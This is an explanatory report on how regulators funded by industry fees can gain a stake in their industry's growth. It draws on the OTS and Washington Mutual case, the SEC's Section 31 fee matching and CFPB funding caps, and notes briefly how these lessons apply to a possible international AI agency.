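# Institutional safeguards that decouple a regulator's budget from industry size

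## How fee income can give a regulator a stake in its industry's growth

A fee-funded regulator is a public body that pays for its work by charging the firms it oversees. This arrangement is common in finance, and many countries also use it for drug, energy and telecommunications regulators. In the United States, national banks pay an assessment to their federal supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), while state-chartered banks pay the state that granted their charter, as Blair and Kushmeider (2006) describe in *Challenges to the Dual Banking System*. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Federal Reserve also examine state banks but don't charge them. Funding varies as much in other countries. *Who pays for banking supervision?*, a study of 90 supervisors, found that central banks are more likely to fund supervision with public money, while separate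 financial authorities are more likely to fund it through a levy.

The usual case for charging the industry is that it is fair. Firms create the risks that make supervision necessary and profit from the public trust it brings, so they and their customers should bear the cost rather than taxpayers at large. Fee income can also keep pace with a growing sector without a new budget fight each year, and it reduces the influence of yearly politics on the agency. Not everyone considers this last effect a benefit. US bank regulators do not depend on an appropriation, which is a legislature's legal permission to spend a stated sum for a stated purpose and period. *The Corporatist Foundations of Financial Regulation*, published in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that this leaves them "legislatively unaccountable".

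If a regulator's fees follow the size of its industry, it gains money when the industry grows and loses money when it restrains that growth. An international AI agency that charged fees to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, would have the same incentive, and there would be no legislature above it to set its budget.

### Four powers in a funding rule

The term "fee-funded" covers very different arrangements, because a funding rule settles four separate matters: who sets the total the regulator may spend, who sets the fee rate, who holds the money between the day a firm pays and the day the regulator spends it, and who keeps the surplus when fees exceed the budget. The fee rate is the charge per unit of the fee base, which may be sales, revenue, assets, computing power or any other measure set by law.

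One body can hold all four powers, or the law can split them, and the splits are easy to misread. A regulator may keep fee money in its own account and still have no say over how much of it to spend. A parliament may write the fee rate into statute, believe that it has thereby controlled the budget, and be wrong. The reason is a single line of arithmetic:

yield = fee rate × fee base

Lawmakers do not set the fee base, which depends on how the industry fares. They can therefore fix either the fee rate or the revenue it yields, but the other will vary with the base.

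An open levy is a fee charged at a fixed rate, and the regulator may spend everything it raises, so the regulator's income rises and falls with the fee base. Under a budget-first levy, a budget decision fixes the total, and officials then calculate the rate that will raise it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's fee formula works this way, tying the rate to the agency's appropriation. Budget elasticity measures the difference between the two levies as the percentage change in a regulator's spendable income when the fee base changes by one percent.

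A regulator that charges 0.2% on industry revenue of $50 billion collects $100 million. If industry revenue doubles, an open levy keeps the rate at 0.2% and the regulator's budget rises to $200 million. Under a budget-first levy with the total still set at $100 million, the rate falls to 0.1% and the budget stays the same. Mixed systems fall in between. If the regulator starts with a fixed grant of $50 million and another $50 million from a 0.1% open levy, the same doubling raises its budget to $150 million.

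| Funding rule | Budget at $50bn base | Budget at $100bn base | Fee rate after doubling | Budget elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open levy | $100m | $200m | 0.2% | 1 |
| Half grant, half open levy | $100m | $150m | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| Budget-first levy | $100m | $100m | 0.1% | 0 |

The definition says "spendable" because a regulator's collections can grow without increasing what it can spend. If the 0.2% rate stays in force but the law caps spending at $100 million, collections double when the industry doubles, yet the regulator's elasticity is still zero, at least while it has no claim on the extra $100 million. If it may save the excess and spend it later, it benefits from the industry's growth as it would under an open levy, but with a delay. This is why the list includes power over the surplus.

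### More work or only more revenue

A regulator may need a larger budget when its industry grows, so a budget elasticity of zero is not always desirable. If twenty firms become forty firms of the same size, the regulator has about twice as many sites to inspect and files to read, and a frozen budget halves the attention each firm gets. If the same twenty firms double their revenue because prices went up, there is little new to inspect. An open levy raises the same extra $100 million in both cases.

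Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2016), in *The Economics of Bank Supervision*, found that the hours supervisors spend on a bank rise less than proportionally with its size. A fee proportional to assets will therefore tend to grow faster than the workload as banks get bigger. If work grew by 0.6% for each 1% of growth in the fee base (a figure invented for illustration), doubling the base would increase the work by about 52%. The regulator in the example would then need $152 million, but an open levy would bring in $200 million. The extra $48 million would be a reward for growth, with no additional work to fund.

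In a downturn the problem reverses, because fee income can fall while the regulator's work grows. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, used confidential examination records from 2000 to 2023 and found that the frequency and length of examinations more than double in the run-up to a bank's failure. At the height of the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors were so short of staff that they had to put most of their effort into banks they already knew to be in trouble. In a later version of their study, Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend also point to several episodes in which supervisory resources ran very short, often during major banking distress. If the fee base in the example falls by half while the work rises by half, an open levy yields $50 million against a need of $150 million. An open levy can therefore be a poor way to fund a regulator even if its officials never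 think about its income.

A designer therefore wants a budget that depends on the regulator's workload and not on how the industry is otherwise doing. But workload is harder to measure than revenue, and the regulator usually measures it. If an agency can get more money by reporting more work, it has an incentive to overstate its workload, so someone outside the agency has to check its figures.

### One large payer

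A regulator can depend on a single firm as well as on the industry as a whole, and the two kinds of dependence call for different remedies. If a hundred firms each pay 1% of the fees, treating any one of them harshly puts at most 1% of the budget at risk, and only a decision that affects the whole industry threatens much more. But a dispute with a firm that pays 15% of the fees could put up to 15% of the budget at risk, even if the industry as a whole is growing.

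A budget-first levy only partly removes a regulator's reason to worry about losing a large payer. Suppose the 15% payer in the example leaves. The total stays at $100 million, but the remaining firms, which used to pay $85 million, now have to pay all of it, so their bills rise by nearly 18%. They will complain, and if they can leave too, the regulator has reason to worry about the first departure even though its budget is fixed.

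Critics of fee funding most readily cite the US Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which was created in 1989, after the savings and loan crisis, to charter and regulate thrifts, which are banks that specialise in home loans. Its funding came from semiannual fees that varied with the size, condition and complexity of each thrift's portfolio. Its largest thrift was Washington Mutual (WaMu), with about $300 billion in assets. WaMu provided 12 to 15% of OTS revenue from 2003 to 2008, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010). If the roughly 765 thrifts that OTS oversaw in 2009 had split the fees evenly, each would have paid around 0.13%. The subcommittee's final report, also titled *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, put WaMu's fees at no less than $30 million a year, which implies total OTS revenue of at least about $200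 million.

OTS examiners repeatedly found serious faults in WaMu's lending and risk management, and they reported underwriting failures to the bank's board every year from 2003 to 2008. Each time, WaMu promised to fix the problems but did not. OTS took no enforcement action on its criticisms until 2008. It took its first formal action on September 7 of that year and closed the bank eighteen days later, in the largest bank failure in US history.

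OTS's response to the joint guidance on risky mortgages that the federal bank regulators drafted in 2006 comes close to showing this incentive at work. OTS argued for looser standards than the other agencies wanted, using data that WaMu had supplied, and once the guidance was issued it gave its thrifts more than a year to comply. WaMu had calculated that compliance would cut its loan volume by 33%. Its fees would have fallen by less than that, because OTS charged on the assets a thrift held and WaMu sold or securitised most of the loans it made. But the guidance would still have shrunk OTS's largest fee payer.

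The record does not settle whether the fees caused this. In *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, Levin (2010), who chaired the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, said only that the fees "may be" part of the answer. He gave more weight to a 2007 email in which the OTS director, John Reich, called WaMu's chief executive "my largest constituent". The subcommittee's exhibit list has a longer version, "my largest constituent assetwise", which shows that Reich was referring to the size of the bank. Size did drive the fees, but the email is weaker evidence of a concern with money than the short quotation suggests.

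The documents support other explanations at least as well. WaMu was profitable until 2006, and the OTS examiner in charge wrote in 2005 that it was hard to justify more than "constantly nagging" a bank that had not yet suffered real losses. OTS also thought that loans WaMu meant to sell were somebody else's problem. Reich told the senators that a run on the bank, not regulators' failures, brought WaMu down, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *WaMu failed because of run on bank, former regulatory chief says*. Depositors did withdraw about $17 billion in eight days in September 2008, but the run explains when WaMu collapsed better than it explains why five years passed without enforcement.

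The FDIC's disagreement with OTS over WaMu is consistent with the incentive explanation, but the agencies' legal duties could also explain it. As backup regulator, the FDIC rated WaMu as riskier than OTS did and pressed for a downgrade that OTS resisted. Its financial interest was opposite to OTS's, since WaMu's failure threatened an insurance fund that then held about $45 billion. The FDIC also had a legal duty to protect that fund.

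A failed bank pays no fees, so a regulator that cared about its income over ten years had good reason to keep WaMu sound. Fee dependence leads to leniency only if officials look just a year or two ahead, or if they fear that the bank will switch to another regulator, as US banks could. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) note in *Inconsistent Regulators* that the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to OTS supervision in 2007 by becoming a thrift, after the OCC had stepped up its scrutiny of property appraisals and the Federal Reserve had been critical of one of its main loan types. A regulator that gains a lender for such reasons knows that stricter supervision could drive others away.

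### What bank examinations can show about fees

Generalizing beyond a single case requires evidence from many banks and a way to account for the fact that banks choose their regulator when they choose their charter. If the banks under a lenient regulator look different, weak banks may have sought that regulator out.

Agarwal and three other economists compared the ratings that federal and state examiners gave to the same state-chartered banks between 1996 and 2010. The Riegle Act of 1994 let the two groups take turns examining a bank every 12 or 18 months, so the schedule determined which group came, regardless of the bank's condition. At each visit, the examiners give the bank a CAMELS rating, a score from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) that covers capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.

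Federal examiners were tougher than state examiners. They made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a 3 or worse, but only 45% of upgrades. Moving from a state to a federal examiner worsened a bank's rating by about a third of a standard deviation of that bank's ratings over time. The gap in ratings was widest on the management score, where examiners have the most discretion. Under federal examiners, banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital relative to their assets and earned less.

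The leniency seems to have done harm. The more harshly federal examiners had rated a bank in the past relative to state examiners, the more likely it was to end up in serious trouble; a one-standard-deviation increase in that gap raised the likelihood by 40%. Correia and colleagues later used the same rotation to study the 2008 crisis. Banks that happened to draw the stricter examiner early on were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, against an average failure rate of 3.4%, and those that failed cost the insurance fund around 9% less relative to their assets. One drawback was that banks with the stricter examiner also lent less.

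Comparing state and federal bank examiners is an appealing way to study fee funding, because state supervisors are funded by assessment fees roughly proportional to bank assets, while the Fed and the FDIC charge nothing for their examinations. State examiners are more lenient, but they differ from federal examiners in much besides funding, and Agarwal and colleagues found stronger candidates for the cause. The gap in leniency widened by about 50% for each standard deviation increase in local unemployment, which suggests that state officials go easy on banks when local jobs are at risk. It was also wider in states that spent less on training examiners and whose examiners were less experienced. It had no systematic relation to the state banking department's budget per dollar of assets under supervision.

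The paper tested the effect of fees only indirectly. It had no data on what each bank paid, so it used bank size as a stand-in. State examiners were about 30% more lenient, relative to federal ones, towards a bank one standard deviation larger. Examiners may be gentler with the banks that pay most, but the result fits equally well with a state's concern for a large local employer and lender, the fear that a large bank will switch charter, or the greater difficulty of examining large banks. The paper acknowledges these alternatives.

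They also tested whether it matters who controls a state regulator's money, which is close to the question of who sets the total. Examiners appeared more lenient in states where the legislature had some control over the funds, but the effect disappeared once the analysis included the other measures. The result is therefore only a warning against assuming that legislative control of the budget brings rigour. They also raise a difficulty for any simple remedy. Even where a state's fees go into a general fund, the regulator may still care how large its banks are, because large banks help it justify its next request for money and staff.

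It is uncertain how much this research shows about capture, the tendency of regulators to serve the firms they oversee. The abstract of an earlier version of *Inconsistent Regulators* listed industry capture as a possible explanation for differences between states, but by 2013 the paper reported no support for corruption, including the "revolving door" through which examiners leave for jobs in finance. *Bank Supervision*, a review of the field by Hirtle and Kovner (2020), calls the evidence on supervisors' incentives mixed and notes that recent work suggests capture may not play a large role in the United States and Europe. The rotation sample also includes only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination. Its average bank had assets of $95 million to $160 million in 1996, and none was nearly as important to its regulator's fee income as Washington Mutual was.

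A direct test would hold the regulator constant and vary the fee. For example, researchers could look at points where a fee schedule changes slope, so that two banks of nearly the same size and condition add different amounts to the regulator's income as they grow. If supervision is softer where the fee is higher, and nothing else changes at that point, local loyalties and poor training cannot be the reason. This test could isolate the effect of fees, which a comparison of state and federal examiners cannot do. It would provide less evidence about how a regulator behaves when all of its income depends on the industry's size.

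*Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (Kisin and Manela, 2014) examines the funding of bank regulators, so it is closer to the question than the rotation studies are. *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union* lists it as a 2017 working paper. One working paper about one industry cannot support a general estimate of how much more lenient a given amount of fee income makes a regulator, and neither can the rotation studies. The case for breaking the link between budget and industry size therefore rests mainly on caution, because the incentive exists in principle, lenient supervision does measurable harm, and some of the safeguards that remove the incentive are cheap.

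### A question to put to any funding rule

Even without that estimate, a designer can test any funding rule by asking whether a decision that shrinks the industry would also shrink the regulator's budget.

The regulator in the earlier example might consider a ban that would cut the industry's $50 billion revenue by 10%. Under the open levy, its budget would fall from $100 million to $90 million, and officials could work out how many posts were at stake before they voted. Under the budget-first levy, the budget would stay at $100 million this year and the rate would rise from 0.2% to about 0.22%. Later budgets would depend on whether the people who set them treat a smaller industry as a reason for a smaller regulator. If the ban would fall mostly on one firm that pays 15% of the fees and can move to another jurisdiction, the designer also has to work out how losing that firm would affect the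 budget and who would make up the $15 million.

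## Paying fees into the treasury and matching them to an appropriation

Under Section 31 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, collects a fee on sales of shares. Congress now sets the SEC's budget first, and the SEC then sets the fee rate to raise that amount. This largely separates the budget from the volume of trading. If an SEC decision cut share trading by a tenth, the fee rate would rise and the budget would stay the same.

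### How the SEC works out its rate

Section 31, codified under *Transaction fees* in the U.S. Code, requires the SEC to collect fees "designed to recover the costs to the Government of the annual appropriation". Congress therefore has to pass the year's appropriation before the SEC forecasts the fee base, which consists of sales of listed shares and of options on them, but not bonds. Stock exchanges pay the fee on the trades they host, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the brokers' self-regulatory body, pays it on trades elsewhere. Both recover the money from brokers, who usually pass the charge on to the customer who sold.

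The rate then follows from a division:

fee rate = (appropriation − fees already due for the year) ÷ forecast sales for the rest of the year

The SEC's *Order Making Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Adjustments to Transaction Fee Rates* (2026) shows how the agency matches its fees to its appropriation. On February 3, 2026, the president signed an appropriation of $2.149 billion for the SEC. A new fee rate can take effect only 60 days later, and the rate until then was zero, so the SEC had to raise the whole sum from fees on securities sales between April 4 and the end of August, when its fee year closes. It forecast those sales by fitting a trend to ten years of monthly data, which gave about $1.01 trillion a day, or $104.12 trillion for the period.

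$2.149 billion ÷ $104.12 trillion = $20.64 per million

The SEC rounded this to $20.60, so a person who sells $10,000 of shares pays about 21 cents.

The SEC has little room to manipulate its sales forecast. The statute prescribes the method and requires the SEC to consult the budget offices of Congress and the White House, and the SEC publishes the monthly figures it uses. A low forecast would raise the fee rate, but the SEC would gain nothing because it may not spend the extra money. If sales in the first five months of a year suggest that the forecast is off by 10% or more, the SEC must reset the rate from April 1.

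The SEC's fees count as offsetting collections. GAO's *SEC Operations* (2002), a study by the audit office of Congress, explains that the government deducts such money from its spending instead of counting it as revenue. When fees match the appropriation, the SEC's net cost to the federal budget is zero. Because the fees repay an appropriation already made, a collapse in trading would cause a shortfall at the Treasury before it affected the SEC. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly recovers most of its appropriation from licensees.

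### The rate and the budget since 2023

The fee rate for sellers of shares has swung widely in recent years. It was $8.00 per million dollars from February 2023, rose to $27.80 in May 2024, fell to zero on May 14, 2025, and rose again to $20.60 on April 4, 2026. The SEC (2025) announced the zero rate because it expected to have collected its entire 2025 appropriation by the date the rate took effect. Both then and when it ended the zero rate, the SEC (2025, 2026) noted that the change does not directly affect its funding.

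The budgets in the table come from the SEC's *Budget History* and the 2026 order. The last column shows each year's budget divided by that year's sales, which is the single rate that would have raised the budget if charged on all those sales.

| Fiscal year | Sales subject to the fee | SEC budget | Rate per $1m during the year | Even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $142tn | $2.21bn | $22.90, then $8.00 | $15.60 |
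| 2024 | $161tn | $2.19bn | $8.00, then $27.80 | $13.60 |
| 2025 | $198tn | $2.19bn | $27.80, then zero | $11.10 |
| 2026 | $256tn (partly forecast) | $2.15bn | zero, then $20.60 | $8.40 |

Sales grew by 80% between 2023 and 2026, while the SEC's budget fell by nearly 3%. In February 2016 the SEC set a fee rate of $21.80 per million dollars of sales. On that year's sales of about $73 trillion, the rate raises $1.6 billion, almost exactly the agency's budget. If Congress had turned the fee into an open levy, freezing the rate there and letting the SEC keep the yield, the agency would have had about $4.3 billion in 2025, roughly twice its actual budget.

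### From a fixed rate to a matching one

Until 2002, Congress set the rate of the SEC's fee on securities sales by statute. In the 1990s the rate was one three-hundredth of 1%, or about $33 per $1 million of sales. Most of the SEC's fees went to the Treasury as general revenue, and Congress appropriated the agency's budget separately. Even then, more trading automatically raised the Treasury's income but not the amount the SEC could spend.

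During the long stock market boom, the SEC's fees in effect became a tax because they raised far more than the agency's budget. In 2000 the SEC collected $2.27 billion in fees of all kinds, according to GAO, against a budget of $368 million. Congress had lowered the rates in 1996, but share prices and trading volumes rose so fast that collections kept growing.

Congress's *Investor and Capital Markets Fee Relief Act* (2002) cut the rate to $15 per million, stopped the fees from going into general revenue and told the SEC to adjust the rate every year to hit a target in dollars. *Reforming the Section 31 Fee Framework* (2025), a staff report from the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a US research group, traces the matching of fees to the SEC's budget back to this Act. But the Act set the targets for the next ten years, and some were far above the budget. For 2006, the targets for transaction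 and registration fees totaled $2.12 billion, while the SEC's budget was $888 million. A levy with a fixed total can still overcharge the industry if that total isn't tied to what the regulator may spend. Congress made that link only in 2010, in the law that followed the financial crisis, which replaced the target with the appropriation itself starting in fiscal year 2012.

### How this differs from self-funding

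In the 2002 Act, Congress also asked GAO to study what would happen if the SEC became self-funded. Fees already covered the SEC's whole cost, but under the Act's definition a self-funded SEC could keep its fees in the Treasury or in a bank and spend them without an annual appropriation. It would also be exempt from apportionment, in which the White House budget office releases an agency's money in instalments.

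GAO found that Congress controlled some financial regulators' spending more tightly than others'. The bank regulators, including the Office of Thrift Supervision, could spend whatever they collected. The Farm Credit Administration, which oversees lenders to farmers, was also funded entirely by fees from its industry, but it needed Congress's permission each year. In 2001 it could collect up to $40 million and spend about $38 million of that on administration. The SEC was also among the more tightly controlled regulators.

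SEC officials wanted more freedom mainly so the agency could act faster. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, the SEC asked for 100 extra posts to review company filings, enforce the law and give guidance on accounting. Hardly anyone disputed the need, but the request was in a spending bill that Congress was delaying over unrelated matters. A self-funded SEC could have started hiring at once. GAO also saw a drawback, because the SEC would lose an outside check on its spending and its own planning was not adequate to replace that check. The agency based each budget on the previous year's appropriation instead of estimating what its work required. GAO made no recommendation either way.

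Self-funding differs from the SEC's arrangement only in who sets the total. A self-funded regulator can fix its budget first and then calculate the fee rate. Seligman (2004), in *Self-Funding for the Securities and Exchange Commission*, proposed something close to this. The SEC would set its own assessments once or twice a year, as the Federal Reserve Board does, only to recover its costs and keep a contingency reserve, and it would send Congress audited accounts. Its budget would not rise automatically with trading. But the SEC, which measures its own workload, would also decide how much money the work deserved, and Congress would see the figures only after the SEC had spent the money.

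### Late budgets and unstable rates

The most visible fault of Section 31 is that late appropriations delay changes to the fee rate. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation reports that Congress has passed the regular appropriations on time in only four years since fiscal year 1977, and that the delay averages three to four months. The SEC must keep charging the previous year's rate until 60 days after its appropriation is enacted.

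In fiscal year 2024, the SEC's initial rate of $8.00 was too low, so in late May it raised the rate to $27.80 to make up the difference in the few months that remained. The $27.80 rate carried over into fiscal year 2025, when $11.10 would have been enough, and stayed in force because Congress did not pass the appropriation until March 15. The SEC could not use the mid-year correction to lower it sooner, because the statute makes that correction subject to the rule on late appropriations. Multiplying the SEC's monthly sales figures by the rate in force gives about $3.7 billion in fees for fiscal year 2025, about $1.5 billion more than the budget. Payers did not get this excess back through the next year's rate. When the SEC calculated the 2026 rate, it subtracted only the fees already due for 2026, which were zero, and set out to raise the full $2.149 billion.

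These swings did not affect the SEC's budget, so the safeguard worked. They harmed people who sold shares in months when the fee was high, but only slightly. Swings like these would matter much more in an industry with a few large payers. A frontier developer would have reason to complain if it owed $20 million one year and $50 million the next for the same supervision.

The staff report proposes that the SEC recalculate the rate at the start of every fiscal year, using the budget it has requested, and correct it once Congress has set the appropriation. This would remove most of the problem without weakening the safeguard, since the request would set only a provisional rate and would give the SEC no authority to spend. The report also suggests adjusting the rate further during the year, perhaps quarterly, and requiring the SEC to consult the firms that pay the fee about its forecast. More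 frequent adjustment would help with shocks that cannot be forecast, such as the pandemic's effect on the markets in March 2020, when covered sales were 81% higher than in February.

The same report also objects that it is unfair for share traders to pay for an agency that also oversees bond markets. Average daily trading in Treasury securities and corporate bonds was about $1.3 trillion in 2024, twice that in listed shares. Adding bonds to the fee base would give the SEC more money under an open levy, but under a matched levy it would only lower the rate for everyone else, so lawmakers can choose the base for fairness and convenience.

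### A small budget for an agency that costs taxpayers nothing

Worse, Congress can keep a regulator short of money even when fees would easily cover a larger budget. According to Seligman, between 1993 and 2000 the SEC's budget grew by about 6% a year and its staff by less than 1%. Over the same period, the value of securities that companies registered for sale rose from $868 billion to $2.3 trillion. Fees were more than twice the budget in 1993 and about six times it by 2000.

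In 1994 a dispute in Congress over fees and self-funding left the SEC with a stopgap appropriation of $125 million, about $172 million short of what it needed. Congress provided the rest in two laws that autumn, and the SEC had to cut back inspections and enforcement until the second took effect in October. A year later, a Senate committee approved a 20% cut to the SEC's budget, though the final budget was roughly flat. In fiscal year 2001 SEC staff fully reviewed only about 16% of the annual reports that public companies filed, and they had last fully reviewed one of Enron's in 1991.

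Seligman argues that the SEC needs more staff when markets surge, which is also when politicians see least need for a strict regulator. Fraud builds up during the boom, but the extra funding arrives after the crash. On this account, an annual appropriation can move opposite to the workload. An open levy would have served the SEC better in the 1990s, even if it would have raised far more than the agency could sensibly use.

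Collecting fees that cover its full budget has not made the SEC's funding secure since then either. Atkins (2025), the SEC's chairman, told Congress that the agency's funding was deficit neutral and presented a budget with 447 fewer full-time posts than the year before. For fiscal year 2027, the SEC asked for $1.9 billion, 11% less than in 2026, according to Roll Call's *CFTC bucks trend, seeks more money from Congress and proposes fees* (2026). The same article reports that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees futures markets and charges only registration fees, asked for more money and a transaction fee. Lawmakers had rejected that fee before. Thomson Reuters' *House GOP Calls for IRS, SEC Funding Cuts* describes a House bill that would also cut the SEC's budget sharply, though by less than the SEC itself supported.

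Such a cut saves taxpayers nothing, as Sherman, Smith and colleagues (2025), a group of House members, pointed out in a request for full funding. The savings go to people who sell shares, and on the sales the SEC expects for 2026, the difference between $2.149 billion and $1.9 billion is about $1 per $1 million sold, or one cent on a sale of $10,000. Section 31 does not protect the agency if Congress or the SEC's leadership wants it to be smaller for policy reasons.

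### The treasury's own stake in growth

If fees go to the treasury and the regulator gets a fixed sum, the treasury may acquire the interest in industry growth that the regulator has lost. This happened with the SEC before 2002. In 2001 the SEC collected about $2.1 billion in fees, and Congress let it spend $423 million. GAO notes that the congressional subcommittees responsible for the SEC could use the remaining amount, almost $1.7 billion, to offset spending on other agencies in the same bill.

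The amount was small compared with the whole federal budget, but it mattered to those subcommittees. A busy stock market gave them more to spend on the other agencies they funded, and every dollar they gave the SEC was unavailable to those agencies. The subcommittees therefore had a financial reason to welcome market growth and a separate reason to keep the SEC small. It would be hard to prove that these incentives caused the SEC's lean budgets in the 1990s, because some House members also wanted less regulation for its own sake.

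Fees from applicants have paid for the US Patent and Trademark Office since the early 1990s, but in many years Congress let the Office spend less than it collected, and the difference went towards other federal spending. The America Invents Act of 2011 set up a reserve fund for fees above the Office's appropriation and allowed only the Office to use the money. This stops Congress from spending the fees elsewhere, but Congress can still withhold them because the Office needs an appropriation to draw on the fund.

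Matching the fee to the appropriation is a better answer, because it prevents most of the surplus from arising. When trading grows, the rate falls and the Treasury receives the same amount as before. When Congress gives the SEC another dollar, the SEC raises another dollar in fees, so the subcommittees no longer have to take it from another agency. What remains of the Treasury's stake is accidental. The excess of roughly $1.5 billion in 2025 made federal spending look lower, and the Treasury gained it only because trading was heavy while an old rate was in force. Crediting such an excess to the following year's payers would end even this. (The SEC also has a small reserve fund, fed by registration fees, that lies outside the match.)

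No fee rule can stop a government from having an interest in the growth of an industry that pays taxes and employs voters, but Section 31 at least prevents the SEC itself from gaining revenue when the industry grows.

### Lobbying over the total

The other main objection is that an appropriation lets legislators set the regulator's total budget, and the industry can lobby legislators. A firm that cannot get a lenient examiner might still persuade them to fund a smaller examining staff.

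The SEC's experience after the 1994 elections gives this objection some support. Members of the new Congress introduced legislation to freeze the SEC's budget for five years and cut the number of commissioners from five to three. SEC chairman Arthur Levitt responded by appointing a task force on simpler disclosure, which proposed abolishing 81 SEC rules and 22 forms. Seligman describes this as backpedalling to head off harsher legislation and thinks it may have helped Levitt in a difficult budget round. The SEC adopted several of the proposals but left the main disclosure system largely intact. A regulator with nothing to gain from a growing market had still softened some of its rules, partly to avoid harsher legislation. However, Seligman does not attribute the threat to industry lobbying over the budget, and he argues that the SEC's history does not fit the idea of an agency captured by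 the firms it regulates.

Defenders of appropriations can reply that this kind of pressure is at least visible. Since 2010, the SEC has had to send its budget request to Congress and the White House at the same time, and the president must pass it on unaltered, so anyone can compare what the SEC asked for with what it got. From 1992 to 2001, the White House budget office trimmed the request in seven of the ten years before Congress received it. A firm that wants a smaller SEC also has to persuade a majority of legislators, and a general cut may do little for the firm's own case.

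This safeguard is weaker than it looks, because a legislature can attach conditions to the money it appropriates. Thomson Reuters reports that in 2025 the House committee's funding bill threatened the budget of the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that writes US accounting rules, unless it withdrew a rule on tax disclosure. The committee left that language out of its next bill. But the threat shows that legislators can use a budget to go after a single decision, which the safeguard was meant to stop the industry from doing through its fees.

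The SEC's budget has also grown by 183% over twenty years, from $760 million to $2.15 billion, according to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation. The SEC's own figures show a rise of about 140% between 2005, when the budget was $913 million, and 2025. Most of the large increases followed a scandal or crisis. The budget rose from $514 million in 2002 to $913 million in 2005, after Enron and other accounting scandals, and from $953 million in 2009 to $1.32 billion in 2012, after the financial crisis. It stayed nearly flat from 2023 to 2026 while securities sales boomed.

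Section 31 therefore removes only the automatic link between market size and the SEC's budget. SEC officials who want a larger agency still have some reason to welcome larger markets, but they have to convince Congress that the growth has brought them more work.

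## Choosing a cap on fees or spending

A legislature that does not want to vote on a regulator's budget every year can set a limit in law and let the regulator choose its spending within it. The limit can be a fixed sum for the whole agency, a ceiling on what each firm pays, or a percentage of the industry's revenue or income. All three protect against excessive charges, but only some keep the regulator's budget independent of the industry's size.

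### One regulator under three caps

Suppose ten firms each have revenue of $5 billion and their regulator spends $100 million a year. A legislature willing to let the regulator spend 10% more could cap total fees at an inflation-adjusted $110 million, cap each firm's fee at $11 million, or cap fees at 0.22% of industry revenue. At the industry's present size, each option allows total fees of $110 million. The table shows how the maximum changes as the industry changes, ignoring inflation.

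| Change in the industry | Fixed sum | Ceiling per payer | Percentage of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $110m | $110m | $110m |
| The ten firms double their revenue | $110m | $110m | $220m |
| Ten more firms of the same size enter | $110m | $220m | $220m |
| Four of the ten firms close | $110m | $66m | $66m |
| All ten firms lose half their revenue | $110m | $110m | $55m |

The percentage cap protects firms by limiting fees to 0.22% of revenue. But when revenue doubles, the regulator can collect twice as much. If it spends up to the limit, its budget elasticity is 1, the same as under an open levy. A ceiling per payer has an elasticity of 0 when existing firms grow and 1 when the number of firms changes. Only the fixed sum has an elasticity of 0 in both cases, but it protects individual firms the least. If ten firms split a fixed budget of $100 million equally and four of them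 close, the fee for each remaining firm rises from $10 million to $16.7 million.

A cap affects the budget only when the regulator would otherwise spend more, but the regulator's own decisions can push a percentage cap below its current spending. If a regulator spends $100 million under a cap of $110 million, a ban that cut industry revenue by 10% would lower the cap to $99 million. A much higher percentage would avoid this but do little to restrain fees.

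### A fixed sum that Congress cut by almost half

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces US consumer finance law, charges no fees to the lenders it supervises. It draws its money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which created the CFPB, requires the Federal Reserve to transfer whatever sum the CFPB's director considers reasonably necessary, up to a cap. From fiscal year 2013 the formula was:

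cap = 12% × the Federal Reserve's operating expenses in 2009 × growth in public-sector pay

Those expenses were about $4.98 billion, so the starting cap was about $598 million. By fiscal year 2025, the pay index had raised it to about $823 million. Congress passed the Act after 2009 had ended, so nobody could inflate that year's expenses to raise the cap. Neither a lending boom nor a crackdown on lenders changed it.

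The Washington Times (2025) calls this an "odd funding scheme", and trade groups for payday lenders argued that it was unconstitutional because the CFPB's funding needed no annual vote. The Supreme Court upheld the funding 7–2 in May 2024. The majority held that an appropriation only has to identify a source of public money and the purposes for which an agency may spend it. So in the United States, a standing cap can replace an annual budget vote.

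In July 2025 Congress cut the 12% in the formula to 6.5%, which lowered the CFPB's cap for that year from $823 million to about $446 million. An early Senate draft would have cut the percentage to zero. The cut was unrelated to the size of the consumer finance industry. Because the cap depended on one percentage set by Congress, a narrow majority that disliked the agency could change it in a single line of a budget law.

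A cap also doesn't guarantee that the money will arrive. Dodd-Frank requires the Federal Reserve to pay the CFPB out of its "combined earnings". PYMNTS notes that the Federal Reserve began losing money in September 2022, after rising interest rates increased what it had to pay banks on their deposits. On November 7, 2025, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that "earnings" meant profits and that the CFPB therefore had no earnings to draw on. According to Fortune (2025), the argument had circulated in conservative legal circles since the losses began, but no court had tested it.

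Judge Amy Berman Jackson rejected this argument on December 30, 2025, holding that "earnings" meant revenue. Banking Dive reports that she also pointed out that the transfers had continued without difficulty after 2022. Russell Vought, who is both the CFPB's acting director and President Trump's budget director, told her on January 9 that he had asked the Federal Reserve for money. In March 2026 Judge Edward Davila ruled for three groups that brought a separate case in California. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal judge rules CFPB must continue to ask Federal Reserve for funds* (2026) quotes him calling the administration's plans a "transparent attempt" to close the agency. *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (Berry, 2026) reported in late September that another federal judge had found the attempt unlawful and unconstitutional, which makes three such rulings.

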